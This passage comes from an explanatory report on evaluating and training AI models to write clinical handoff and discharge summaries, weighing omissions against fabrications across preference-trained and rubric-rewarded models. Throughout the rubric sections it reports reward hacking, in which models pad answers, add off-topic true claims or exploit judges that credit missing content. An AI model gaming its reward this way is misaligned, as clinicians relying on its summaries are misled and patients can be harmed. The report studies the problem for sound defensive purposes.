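The differences in overall quality and hallucinations could be due to chance, and the reviewers showed no significant preference for either author. A reward model trained on their choices would probably not have learned to score the physicians' accounts higher as a group.

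The reviewers evidently noticed that the AI accounts were less complete, because they rated them lower for comprehensiveness. They seem to have accepted this in return for concise, coherent writing. That may have been reasonable in most cases, since the average potential for harm was below 1, the score for inconvenience or emotional distress. But the AI accounts' potential for harm was more than twice that of the physicians' accounts, and the overall preferences did not reflect this. Of the 11 errors that could have caused permanent harm (six in AI accounts and five in physicians'), ten were omissions. The study therefore supports the point about size better than the assumption that raters rarely notice omissions.

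A larger Dutch study from April 2025, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found a similar pattern. Eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for each group, but both reviewers of a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician wrote it and only 85.3% when AI did. Omissions may explain the difference in trust, since correctness did not differ significantly.

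Overall preferences can also hide false statements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by AI, and another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. None of the ten categories covered a missing fact, but a refusal in effect omits the whole answer, which is hard to overlook. In a second experiment, workers missed more factual errors when the text sounded confident.

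Training on such preferences may therefore also fail to reduce fabrications. Choi and colleagues compared models before and after training on the Reddit comparisons. On an automated check of whether the source supports the summary, the original model scored 89.2 out of 100, the DPO version 88.1, and the version trained with reinforcement learning 83.1.

### When raters can see what is missing

The Reddit experiment shows that preference training can improve coverage. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on preferences scored higher on all four than those trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and the improvement was largest for coverage.

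The reward model was also sensitive to small differences in meaning. In one test, people made minimal edits to improve summaries. The larger of two reward models scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%).

These raters had unusually good conditions for noticing omissions. The posts were short, and the summaries were under 48 tokens. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored how often they agreed. The raters judged quality by how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary, which is close to the night doctor's position. In the terms of the worked example, d would probably be high for these raters. A rater can easily remember a whole Reddit post, but not a hospital admission with 580 sentences of notes.

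### Does rewarding length protect critical facts?

Preference training can favor longer summaries. The models trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and the reward model favored length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

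Raters who prefer short summaries penalize complete ones. A preference for length could offset that penalty, but it rewards any extra words equally. A 20-word account of a patient's old kidney stone would add five times as much reward as the four-word instruction "Repeat potassium at 22:00."

*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows what models may add when they treat length as quality. The researchers asked eight models to write five summaries of each Reddit post, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5. The summaries written for higher scores were nearly always longer. In a typical example, GPT-4o added details including the ages of the people in the post, which readers didn't need in order to understand the problem. Where people disagreed with the models' scores, they tended to prefer the shorter summary if the other was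 much longer and denser.

Training harder against a reward model doesn't fix such biases either. Stiennon and colleagues found that as they optimized an early reward model more strongly, summaries improved at first, then got worse. Eventually, people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

### Rewarding accuracy alone

A developer worried about fabrications might reward only accuracy. This could increase omissions, because the easiest way for a model to avoid false statements is to make fewer statements. Experiments on general questions show that this sometimes happens.

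In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models partly on questions about long documents, including requests for summaries. An answer earned the main reward only if a judge found support for every claim in it. This rule strongly favors short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 14 claims is entirely right 49% of the time, and one with 6 claims 74%.

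On a test with supplied documents, training cut one model's claims per answer from 14.2 to 6.2 and raised the share that were supported from 85.2% to 95.4%. The number of supported claims per answer therefore fell from about 12 to 6, so the model lost far more supported claims than unsupported ones. This happened even though the reward included a small penalty for uninformative answers. Some of the lost claims were probably padding, but the test didn't measure their importance. When the team rewarded the number of claims directly, answers became longer but less accurate.

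Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the effect depends on the method. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a checker that splits each answer into claims and searches the web for evidence.

| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Judge preferred it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | — |
| Imitating the most accurate of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
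| The same, then DPO on accuracy | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |

Training the model to imitate the most accurate answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. For DPO, the researchers paired only answers of similar length, because otherwise the more accurate answer would usually be the shorter one and the model would learn to write less.

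Reinforcement learning on accuracy alone increased the number of supported claims. This may be partly because the formula divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a single true claim scores 0.5 and 50 true claims score 0.98. But the judge rated the answers lower, and Chen and colleagues found that some of the added facts were less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

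Adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's raised the judge's preference to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), a comparison of such methods, warns that a model can still exploit one reward that includes a relevance term by adding true but off-topic claims. A model trained this way could write a handoff summary that is full of accurate background but omits the potassium test.

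### Preference training on clinical summaries

Developers can create the flaws themselves instead of relying on raters to notice omissions. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT damage clinicians' discharge instructions by adding content or leaving out important content. They then used DPO to train two small models to prefer the originals. In the worked example's terms, d is 1 because the original is always labeled as preferred.

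The damaged versions were about as long as the originals, so the models couldn't just learn to prefer longer texts. Two medical students reviewed a sample of the edits. Of the edits they considered harmful to accuracy, 49% removed useful content the clinician had included. Omissions were therefore a substantial part of the training signal.

Factuality scores were 4.7% higher for Llama 2 and 8% higher for GPT-2 than after ordinary training on clinicians' summaries. Neither these scores nor the team's ROUGE scores count omissions, so it is unclear whether the models learned to include more of the critical facts. The method also treats every damaged summary as equally bad, and the clinicians' originals may themselves lack important facts.

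*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) addresses this last problem in radiology, where radiologists don't mention every finding and a model trained on their reports can learn to leave findings out. The method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent when it builds and learns from preference pairs. It improved detection rates for several conditions but requires a good estimate of how common each finding really is. A similar correction might help with handoffs, where past summaries often lack pending tasks.

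*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, May 2026) targets fabrications instead. Llama 3.1 8B turned hospital courses into discharge instructions, an automated detector flagged unsupported content, and the model revised its draft. DPO then trained the model to prefer the revision to the first draft. Blinded clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the original model's summaries and 15 in the trained model's.

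All of the improvement came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. The clinicians did not count omissions, but they rated relevance, which in summary evaluations usually means how well the summary selects important content. Relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, which is some evidence against a large increase in omissions.

The other versions that the team tested make this less reassuring. MedCat and MedAlign are the two detectors they used.

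| Version | Hallucinations | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29 | 3.23 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCat | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 22 | 3.95 |
| Preference training on MedCat revisions | 15 | 3.90 |

Simply asking the model to revise its draft raised relevance the most. Among the four improved versions, those with fewer hallucinations also had lower relevance. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they are consistent with some useful content being removed along with unsupported statements, which could only be checked by counting omissions.

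The task also makes omissions less likely than in many handoffs, because the model worked from a hospital course rather than the whole chart. A clinician had already selected the important events for the hospital course.

### Adding the size of the harm

Raters can also record how much better one summary is than another. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer per pair than only choosing the better answer. The reward model then learns to make the difference between its scores, r(A) − r(B), match the stated amount, w, by minimizing (r(A) − r(B) − w)².

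For handoffs, w could be the expected harm that the better summary avoids. Take the earlier illustrative values of 4.5 points for the missing potassium test, 9.0 for the false normal result and 0.005 for the missing kidney stone. Suppose 20% of raters notice each omission, 60% notice the false result, and the rest see no difference between the summaries. The reward model would learn the average of their judgments:

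| Flaw | Expected harm | Noticed by | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium test missing | 4.5 | 20% | 0.9 |
| Repeat potassium falsely normal | 9.0 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Old kidney stone missing | 0.005 | 20% | 0.001 |

The potassium test now counts far more than the kidney stone, a difference that ordinary comparisons could not produce when raters noticed both equally often. But the false result counts six times as much as the missing test, when it should count twice as much. Recording the size of the harm doesn't make up for omissions that raters overlook.

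A developer can also weight pairs after collecting them. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) mentions one such method, MMedPO, which weights each pair by its clinical relevance. Another option is to replace the overall comparison with a list of facts to check.

### Preferences from receivers

No one seems to have published preferences from clinicians who had just taken over the care of the patients being summarized. The San Francisco study came closest. Its reviewers included three primary care physicians and five skilled nursing facility physicians, who normally receive discharge summaries, but they were not taking over these patients' care. Both groups found the AI summaries more concise but less comprehensive.

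Asking receivers to choose between drafts would not solve the problem if they had to choose before starting work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that preference training can fail when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. At 20:00, the night doctor has seen only the summaries, so she may well prefer the draft with the fabricated normal result because it seems to answer her question.

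If the patient's potassium had risen again overnight, she would probably rate the incomplete summary much lower at 08:00. Collecting preferences at the end of the shift could reveal more omissions, but mainly those that caused trouble that night. She would still be unlikely to notice a missing penicillin allergy, because most patients don't need an antibiotic overnight.

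## Can a training reward be written to count omissions?

A developer can write a reward that counts omissions by listing the facts a summary should contain and having a judge check each one. But training on this reward doesn't guarantee better summaries. In experiments, some models earned more points by writing longer answers with more false claims, and some judges gave credit for content that wasn't there. None of the experiments below trained a model to write handoff summaries; they used chest radiographs, health questions and notes from clinic visits.

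### How a rubric reward works

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. The weight is positive for something the text should contain and negative for something it should not. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The usual formula, as given in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

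A negative total counts as zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that awards points for each penalty the text avoids. In both cases, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Unlike a simple preference between two summaries, the reward can reflect how much each flaw matters.

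A short rubric for the hypothetical 70-year-old might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the night doctor to check the repeat potassium at 22:00 | +10 |
| Gives the penicillin allergy and the past anaphylaxis | +8 |
| Describes the high potassium and its treatment | +6 |
| Marks the patient as a watcher | +4 |
| Mentions his poor kidney function | +4 |
| Gives a test result that is not in the record | −10 |
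| Gives an allergy that is not in the record | −2 |

A complete and correct summary earns all 32 points and scores 1. The draft that omits the repeat test earns 22 points and scores 0.69. The draft with the invented normal result also omits the instruction for the night doctor to check the test, and it gets a 10-point penalty, so it scores 12/32, or 0.38. The draft with the false result loses twice as many points as the one with the omission, which matches the expected-harm estimates above.

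These scores assume a careful judge. A judge that accepts any mention of a repeat potassium test would give the second draft 0.69 as well. If it also did not detect that the result was invented, it would give the draft full marks.

### A penalty for leaving findings out

*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, October 2026) tested a reward with and without a penalty for omissions. A model was trained to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest radiograph. A judge then read the checklist, without seeing the image, and decided whether it supported one sentence from a radiology report, such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). The model had not seen that sentence. The checklist earned 1 point if the judge's verdict matched the image's label and 0 if it didn't. Software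 had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and no radiologist checked them.

The model could leave findings off the checklist. During training, the researchers marked each omitted finding as absent before the judge read the list, so omitting a finding carried no greater penalty than marking it absent.

Before training, the model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The team trained a second, older model only once. It went from listing 2.2 findings to listing exactly one, the finding it marked as present.

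The researchers measured accuracy on pairs of images whose labels differed only in the finding that the sentence described. They added the percentage of sentences accepted for the matching image to the percentage rejected for the other image, then subtracted 100, so a judge that ignores the image scores 0.

On new patients, training raised the main model's score by an average of 12.6 points when a fixed rule compared the checklist with the sentence, and by 11.8 points when the judge was MedGemma, a medical model not used in the training. Both scores started at 2 to 3 points, so the trained checklists were still far from accurate. Training produced no detectable improvement in the second model.

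The team then repeated the main model's three runs with a penalty:

reward = verdict (1 or 0) − 0.25 × (findings left out / 12)

The reward could not fall below zero. A checklist that led to a correct verdict but lacked six findings would therefore earn 0.875.

With the penalty, every checklist in all three runs included all 12 findings, but accuracy did not detectably change. On new patients, the average difference from the earlier runs was between −1.5 and +0.4 points, depending on the judge. In one run, the model marked a finding as present on 46% of the images where the report denied it, compared with 28% in the matching run without the penalty. In the other two runs, it marked fewer findings as present than before.

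The judges also differed in how they treated missing entries. Vosoughi and colleagues had eight judges read sentences that denied a finding the checklist did not mention. The table shows how often each judge accepted these sentences.

| Judge | Accepted when the denial was correct | Accepted when the denial was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40% | 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45% | 49% |
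| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (used in training) | 64% | 66% |
| MedGemma-4B | 79% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91% | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 97% | 84% |

Some judges treated a missing entry as "absent" and others as "unknown". Neither reading separates correct denials from wrong ones well, because a missing entry contains little information about the image. When the researchers recorded the missing findings as absent, seven of the eight judges accepted at least 97% of the correct denials, but also about 90% or more of the wrong ones.

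The team also tried telling five of the judges that any unlisted finding was absent. This affected the judge used in training and, less consistently, a larger model from the same family. It had no detectable effect on the other three.

The apparent benefit of training also depended on these readings. When the researchers entered the missing findings as absent, the measured improvement rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points with the judge used in training but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with MedGemma. Either change alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them probably isn't.

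A developer could require every handoff summary to include an explicit statement about allergies. But penalizing its absence might teach a model to write "no known allergies" when the chart contains no information about them.

### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Many rubrics already favor completeness. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

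The team trained a small model on medical questions, using rubrics of the first kind and a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models then rated its answers without seeing a rubric.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoidance criteria met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average length (characters) | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Completeness (1 to 7) | 4.56 | 5.63 |
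| Factual correctness (1 to 7) | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The number of incorrect claims rose as well. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

The trained model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Among its answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of them (−0.01). The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. The number of errors matters in a handoff because each false statement can do harm, however many true ones surround it.

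These results don't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the errors, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a comparison model on rubrics with more balanced weights. Inclusion scores, length and the number of claims all rose during training, and a correlation can't show which, if any, drove the others. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but not for other changes during training. The team suggests deliberately changing the weights as a next step.

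### Credit for content that is missing

Rewarding a model for including content discourages omissions only if the judge withholds points when that content is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges often fail to do this. In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

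To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, since Fox and colleagues found it hard to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. Even so, the judges evidently gave a lot of credit for general relevance.

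Training can make this worse. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked which criteria a model newly earned credit for during training. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of this new credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a more accurate judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Common mistakes included giving full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion and accepting a mention of the general topic. In a handoff, a judge could make both mistakes by accepting "monitor potassium" in place of an instruction to check a result at 22:00.

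Fan and Yoon propose that the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three counts. Their method, MetaRubric, also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to criteria the model often fails.

For some tasks, it also adds a quiz in which a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the response. The reward rises with the number of correct answers. The researchers discard any question the small model can answer without the response.

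Models trained with MetaRubric did better on all four medical tests than models trained with an ordinary rubric judge. In a separate comparison, removing the evidence checks lowered one model's score on a difficult set of health conversations by 1.2 points. The team trained each version only once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The quiz could suit handoffs well because it tests what a receiver can learn from the summary alone. One question might ask about the status of the repeat potassium, with "due at 22:00" and "normal" among the options. A model reading the draft that omits the repeat test would have to guess, and one reading the draft with the invented result would probably choose "normal". Someone would still have to decide which facts to ask about.

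### Grouping criteria so that minor facts cannot compensate

A weighted sum lets a model make up for a critical omission by including minor facts. A short summary of the 70-year-old's case that includes only the repeat potassium test and the penicillin allergy scores 18/32, or 0.56, while the longer draft that leaves out the test scores 0.69.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests whether scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores causes harm. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more concrete item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

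Training then raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came only after more than 2,000 characters.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares this with other ways of combining the criteria.

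| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, so the choice of criteria can't fully explain it. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the main benefit comes from not scoring each criterion separately. Every trained version still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model. A language model did all the scoring.

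For the 70-year-old, a developer could put the repeat test, the allergy and both penalties in one group worth 30 points, and the other three criteria in a second group worth 14. The scores would then be:

| Draft | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the repeat test and the allergy | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Repeat test missing | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Repeat test falsely normal | 0.38 | 0.32 |

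The terse draft now scores higher than the one that omits the test, as it should. But the draft with the omission and the draft with the fabrication get the same score, because either error fails the whole group. A draft that left out both the test and the allergy would also score 0.32.

### Correcting a judge before training

Another approach is to find a judge's mistakes before a model learns to exploit them. In October 2026, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues tested this in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, using notes that a small model wrote from recorded clinic visits. Both lead researchers were interns at the scribe company Abridge. The judge scored notes for completeness using a rubric that rewarded documented vital signs, so it also rewarded plausible vital signs that nobody had mentioned.

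Only 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, but training can make a rare flaw common. The researchers' simplified account of training multiplies each possible note's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β makes training favor high-scoring notes more strongly. If 1% of notes have a flaw and the judge scores them 1 point higher than the rest, training with β = 4 raises their share to 36%.

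To correct the judge, the team had a language model rewrite the judge's rubric using eight notes with reference scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians. In one version, the eight notes came from the untrained model. A random sample of eight such notes has about a 12% chance of including at least one with three or more invented vital signs, so the rewrite was likely to miss this problem.

In the other version, which the researchers call envelope sampling, the notes came from a model already optimized for the flawed judge, with extra weight on that model's less likely outputs. Flaws that training would amplify are therefore more likely to appear among the eight notes.

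| | Three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose in both versions, but the original judge assigned them and gave credit for invented vital signs, so it is unclear how many real omissions either version prevented. The same sampling method could in principle reveal omissions that a judge overlooks, if the reference scores account for them.

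### Where the errors go

These experiments suggest a common mechanism, which is that training tends to move errors to whichever side the reward checks less well. Suppose a model can state a fact that has probability p of being true, or leave it out. Including it if it is true earns w points, and stating it if it is false loses v points. The judge mistakenly gives credit for a missing fact with probability a, and it catches a false statement with probability c. Stating the fact raises the expected reward when:

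p > cv / ((1 − a)w + cv)

This is the earlier rule for stating uncertain claims, with the judge's mistakes added. The table uses equal weights of 10 points.

| Judge | a | c | State the fact if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Misses four in five false statements | 0 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Credits four in five missing facts | 0.8 | 1 | 83% |

Although the written rubric is the same in each case, the second judge would train a model to include claims that are probably false, while the third would train it to leave out facts that are probably true.

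The mechanism makes a result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the radiograph experiment, omissions carried no extra penalty in the first three runs, but only one of those runs produced much shorter checklists.

A developer who knew the judge's error rates could adjust the weights. With the second judge, raising the penalty for false statements from 10 to 50 would bring the threshold back to 50%. With the third, raising the reward for inclusion to 50 would do the same. But the error rates can change as the model learns what the judge accepts, as they did with GPT-4o-mini, so the developer would have to keep measuring both rates on the model's latest summaries with a check that isn't part of the reward.

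## How should a clinical evaluation be structured?

A clinical evaluation should start from the facts that the receiver needs, then check whether the summary contains them. It also has to count false statements. A design that does both could have eight steps:

1. Name the handoff and its receiver.
2. Have clinicians list the critical facts from the source record before they see any summary.
3. Grade the severity of each fact with a written rubric.
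4. Report omissions and commission errors separately, each with its denominator.
5. Compare the AI drafts with the human handoffs they would replace.
6. Plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers and automated judges miss.
7. Test whether receivers act correctly.
8. Keep checking after launch.

None of the studies described above took all eight steps, but most of the steps have been tried somewhere.

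### From the chart to an error count

Suppose a hospital wants to test AI drafts for the 20:00 sign-out on the hypothetical 70-year-old's ward. The hospital names the receiver, the night doctor responsible for him until 08:00, so that evaluators know the summary should contain whatever she needs to know or do in those 12 hours. It also saves a copy of the chart as it stood when the AI wrote the draft, so that evaluators don't count a result that arrives ten minutes later as an omission, even though the night doctor needs it.

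Before seeing any summary, two clinicians separately read the saved chart and list the facts the incoming clinician needs. They make their lists first because a fluent summary can seem complete even when it omits some of those facts. A third clinician settles disagreements. The hospital should also keep the original lists, since the number of omissions may depend on which list it uses to count them.

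Next, the clinicians grade each fact. The rubric that Fox and colleagues used first asks whether the next clinician would plausibly act differently, which is a broad test, because a fact can change what a doctor does without any risk of serious harm. A hospital could put a narrower question first: could serious harm follow before anyone corrects the error? The grades might look like this:

| Fact in the chart | Grade | Reason |
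|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium test due at 22:00 | Critical | A dangerous level could go untreated |
| Penicillin allergy with past anaphylaxis | Critical | A dose of penicillin could kill him |
| High potassium that afternoon, and its treatment | Critical | She needs it to recognize that the problem has come back |
| Poor kidney function | Supporting | It helps explain the potassium and affects some drug doses |
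| Kidney stone 20 years ago | Peripheral | It won't affect his care tonight |

Other clinicians might grade his kidney function as critical. Written reasons make such disagreements easier to settle.

The evaluators can now score the four flawed drafts. Suppose each draft contains 15 statements.

| Draft | Critical facts missing | Critical facts wrong | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium test missing | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 15 |
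| Repeat potassium falsely normal | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 15 |
| Penicillin allergy missing | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 15 |
| Sulfonamide allergy invented | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 15 |
| All four | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 2 of 60 (3%) |

The draft with the false result also lacks the instruction to check the test, so the evaluators need a rule to avoid counting the same error twice. Here, they mark a listed fact as missing or wrong, but not both. They should also report the share of drafts that lack at least one critical fact, which is two of four in this example.

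The list of facts is enough to fill in the columns for missing and wrong facts, but to find the invented sulfonamide allergy, somebody has to compare every statement in the draft with the chart. Clinicians can't grade false statements in advance, so they grade them afterwards with the same rubric.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method at Stanford. Senior physicians listed three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI-written discharge summary contained each fact and whether it contradicted any. For one set of summaries, the models' majority vote on whether a fact was present agreed closely with the majority of seven physicians (kappa of 0.81). Individual physicians agreed less closely with the majority of their colleagues (0.67 on average). This suggests a hospital shouldn't rely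 on one human reviewer, even for a question this narrow.

The list would need changes before a hospital could use the method for handoffs. The physicians took the facts from the discharge summary a colleague had written, so a fact the colleague left out was unlikely to get onto the list. Only five of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, which matter a great deal to a night doctor. The physicians could also start from facts suggested by a language model. This saves time, but the model might overlook the same facts as the system under test. Showing clinicians such suggestions only after they have finished their own lists would be safer.

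### Comparison with human handoffs

An error rate for AI drafts means little without the rate for the handoffs they would replace, because human sign-outs also leave out a lot. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, raters noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

The hospital should compare three versions of each handoff: the doctor's own sign-out, the AI draft, and the AI draft after the outgoing doctor has edited it, which is the version the receiver will get. Reviewers should score all three against the same list without knowing who wrote them. If doctors on the ward also talk at handoff, the comparison should include what they say, since a fact missing from the page may come up in conversation. A doctor may also pass on things that nobody charted, such as a relative's worry. The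 evaluators should record these separately, because switching to AI drafts could lose them.

The amount of editing is a poor substitute for an error count. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that physicians in the NYU Langone study described above changed 31.5% of the average AI-written hospital course and 44.8% of the average physician-written one. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI versions were better, but attending physicians later flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions.

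### Planted errors

Reviewers miss errors, so their count differs from the actual number. To measure how many they miss, evaluators remove critical facts from some test summaries, add false statements to others, and mix these with complete, accurate summaries. They must run this test outside live patient care.

The results can be used to correct the count. Suppose reviewers flag an omission in 60% of the summaries with a planted one and in 5% of the sound ones. They then flag 16% of ordinary AI drafts. If t is the true share of drafts with an omission:

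0.16 = 0.60 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

This gives t = 0.20, so one draft in five has an omission, rather than one in six. The same correction works for an automated judge. The correction is only approximate, because real omissions may be easier or harder to notice than planted ones.

### Tests with receivers

Hospitals can use a simulation to learn what receivers will do when facts are missing, which even a perfect count of those facts can't show. Night doctors take over several invented patients. They can read the charts, and a nurse calls them with questions. For each patient, the evaluators randomly assign the doctor a complete summary, a flawed one or a human sign-out. They then record whether the doctor looks for the potassium result at the simulated 22:00 and whether she orders a penicillin when the nurse reports signs of pneumonia.

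If 30% of doctors fail to check the potassium when the draft omits the test, and 4% fail when the draft includes it, the omission raises the failure rate by 26 percentage points. The expected-harm calculation above uses guesses for how often nobody catches an error, and a figure like this could replace them.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a related pilot on chart review, in which physicians who relied on AI summaries of heart failure patients' records tended to complete review tasks more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy. A handoff test should also include deliberately flawed summaries, because good average performance could hide what happens in the rare case when a critical fact is missing.

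### Checks after launch

An AI system can change after a hospital has tested it, for example when the vendor replaces the model. The hospital should therefore keep auditing random samples of drafts and repeat the planted-error test after major changes. Clinicians' comments are useful but can't replace random samples.

An audit of omissions also needs the source. The hospital has to keep the AI draft, the edited version and the chart as it stood at the time. For summaries of conversations, it also has to keep the recording or transcript. Without these records, an auditor can still spot some implausible statements but cannot find what is missing.

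### How many notes are enough?

Life-threatening errors are probably rare, so a small study may easily contain none. If a share p of all notes has such an error, the chance that n randomly chosen notes are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. In the study by Hartman and colleagues, physicians foresaw no life-threatening harm in 50 AI notes, but the true rate could still be about 6% (3/50). Having three physicians rate each note doesn't change this, because 150 ratings still cover only 50 notes.

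To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 notes without any such errors. If it found one, it would need about 4,750 notes in total.

These numbers apply only if reviewers find every error. If they catch only half, the hospital needs twice as many notes, or about 6,000. Repeated notes on the same patient also add less information than notes on different patients, because an allergy the AI leaves out on Monday may well be missing on Tuesday too.

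At 30 minutes per note, reviewing 3,000 notes would take 1,500 hours. A hospital can use its reviewers' time better by oversampling patients for whom an error would matter most, such as those with pending tests, unstable conditions or severe allergies. It should define this group from the chart before anyone sees the drafts.

The overall rate then needs to be corrected. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 handoffs a year, 1,000 of them for high-risk patients, and reviews 500 of the high-risk handoffs and 500 of the others.

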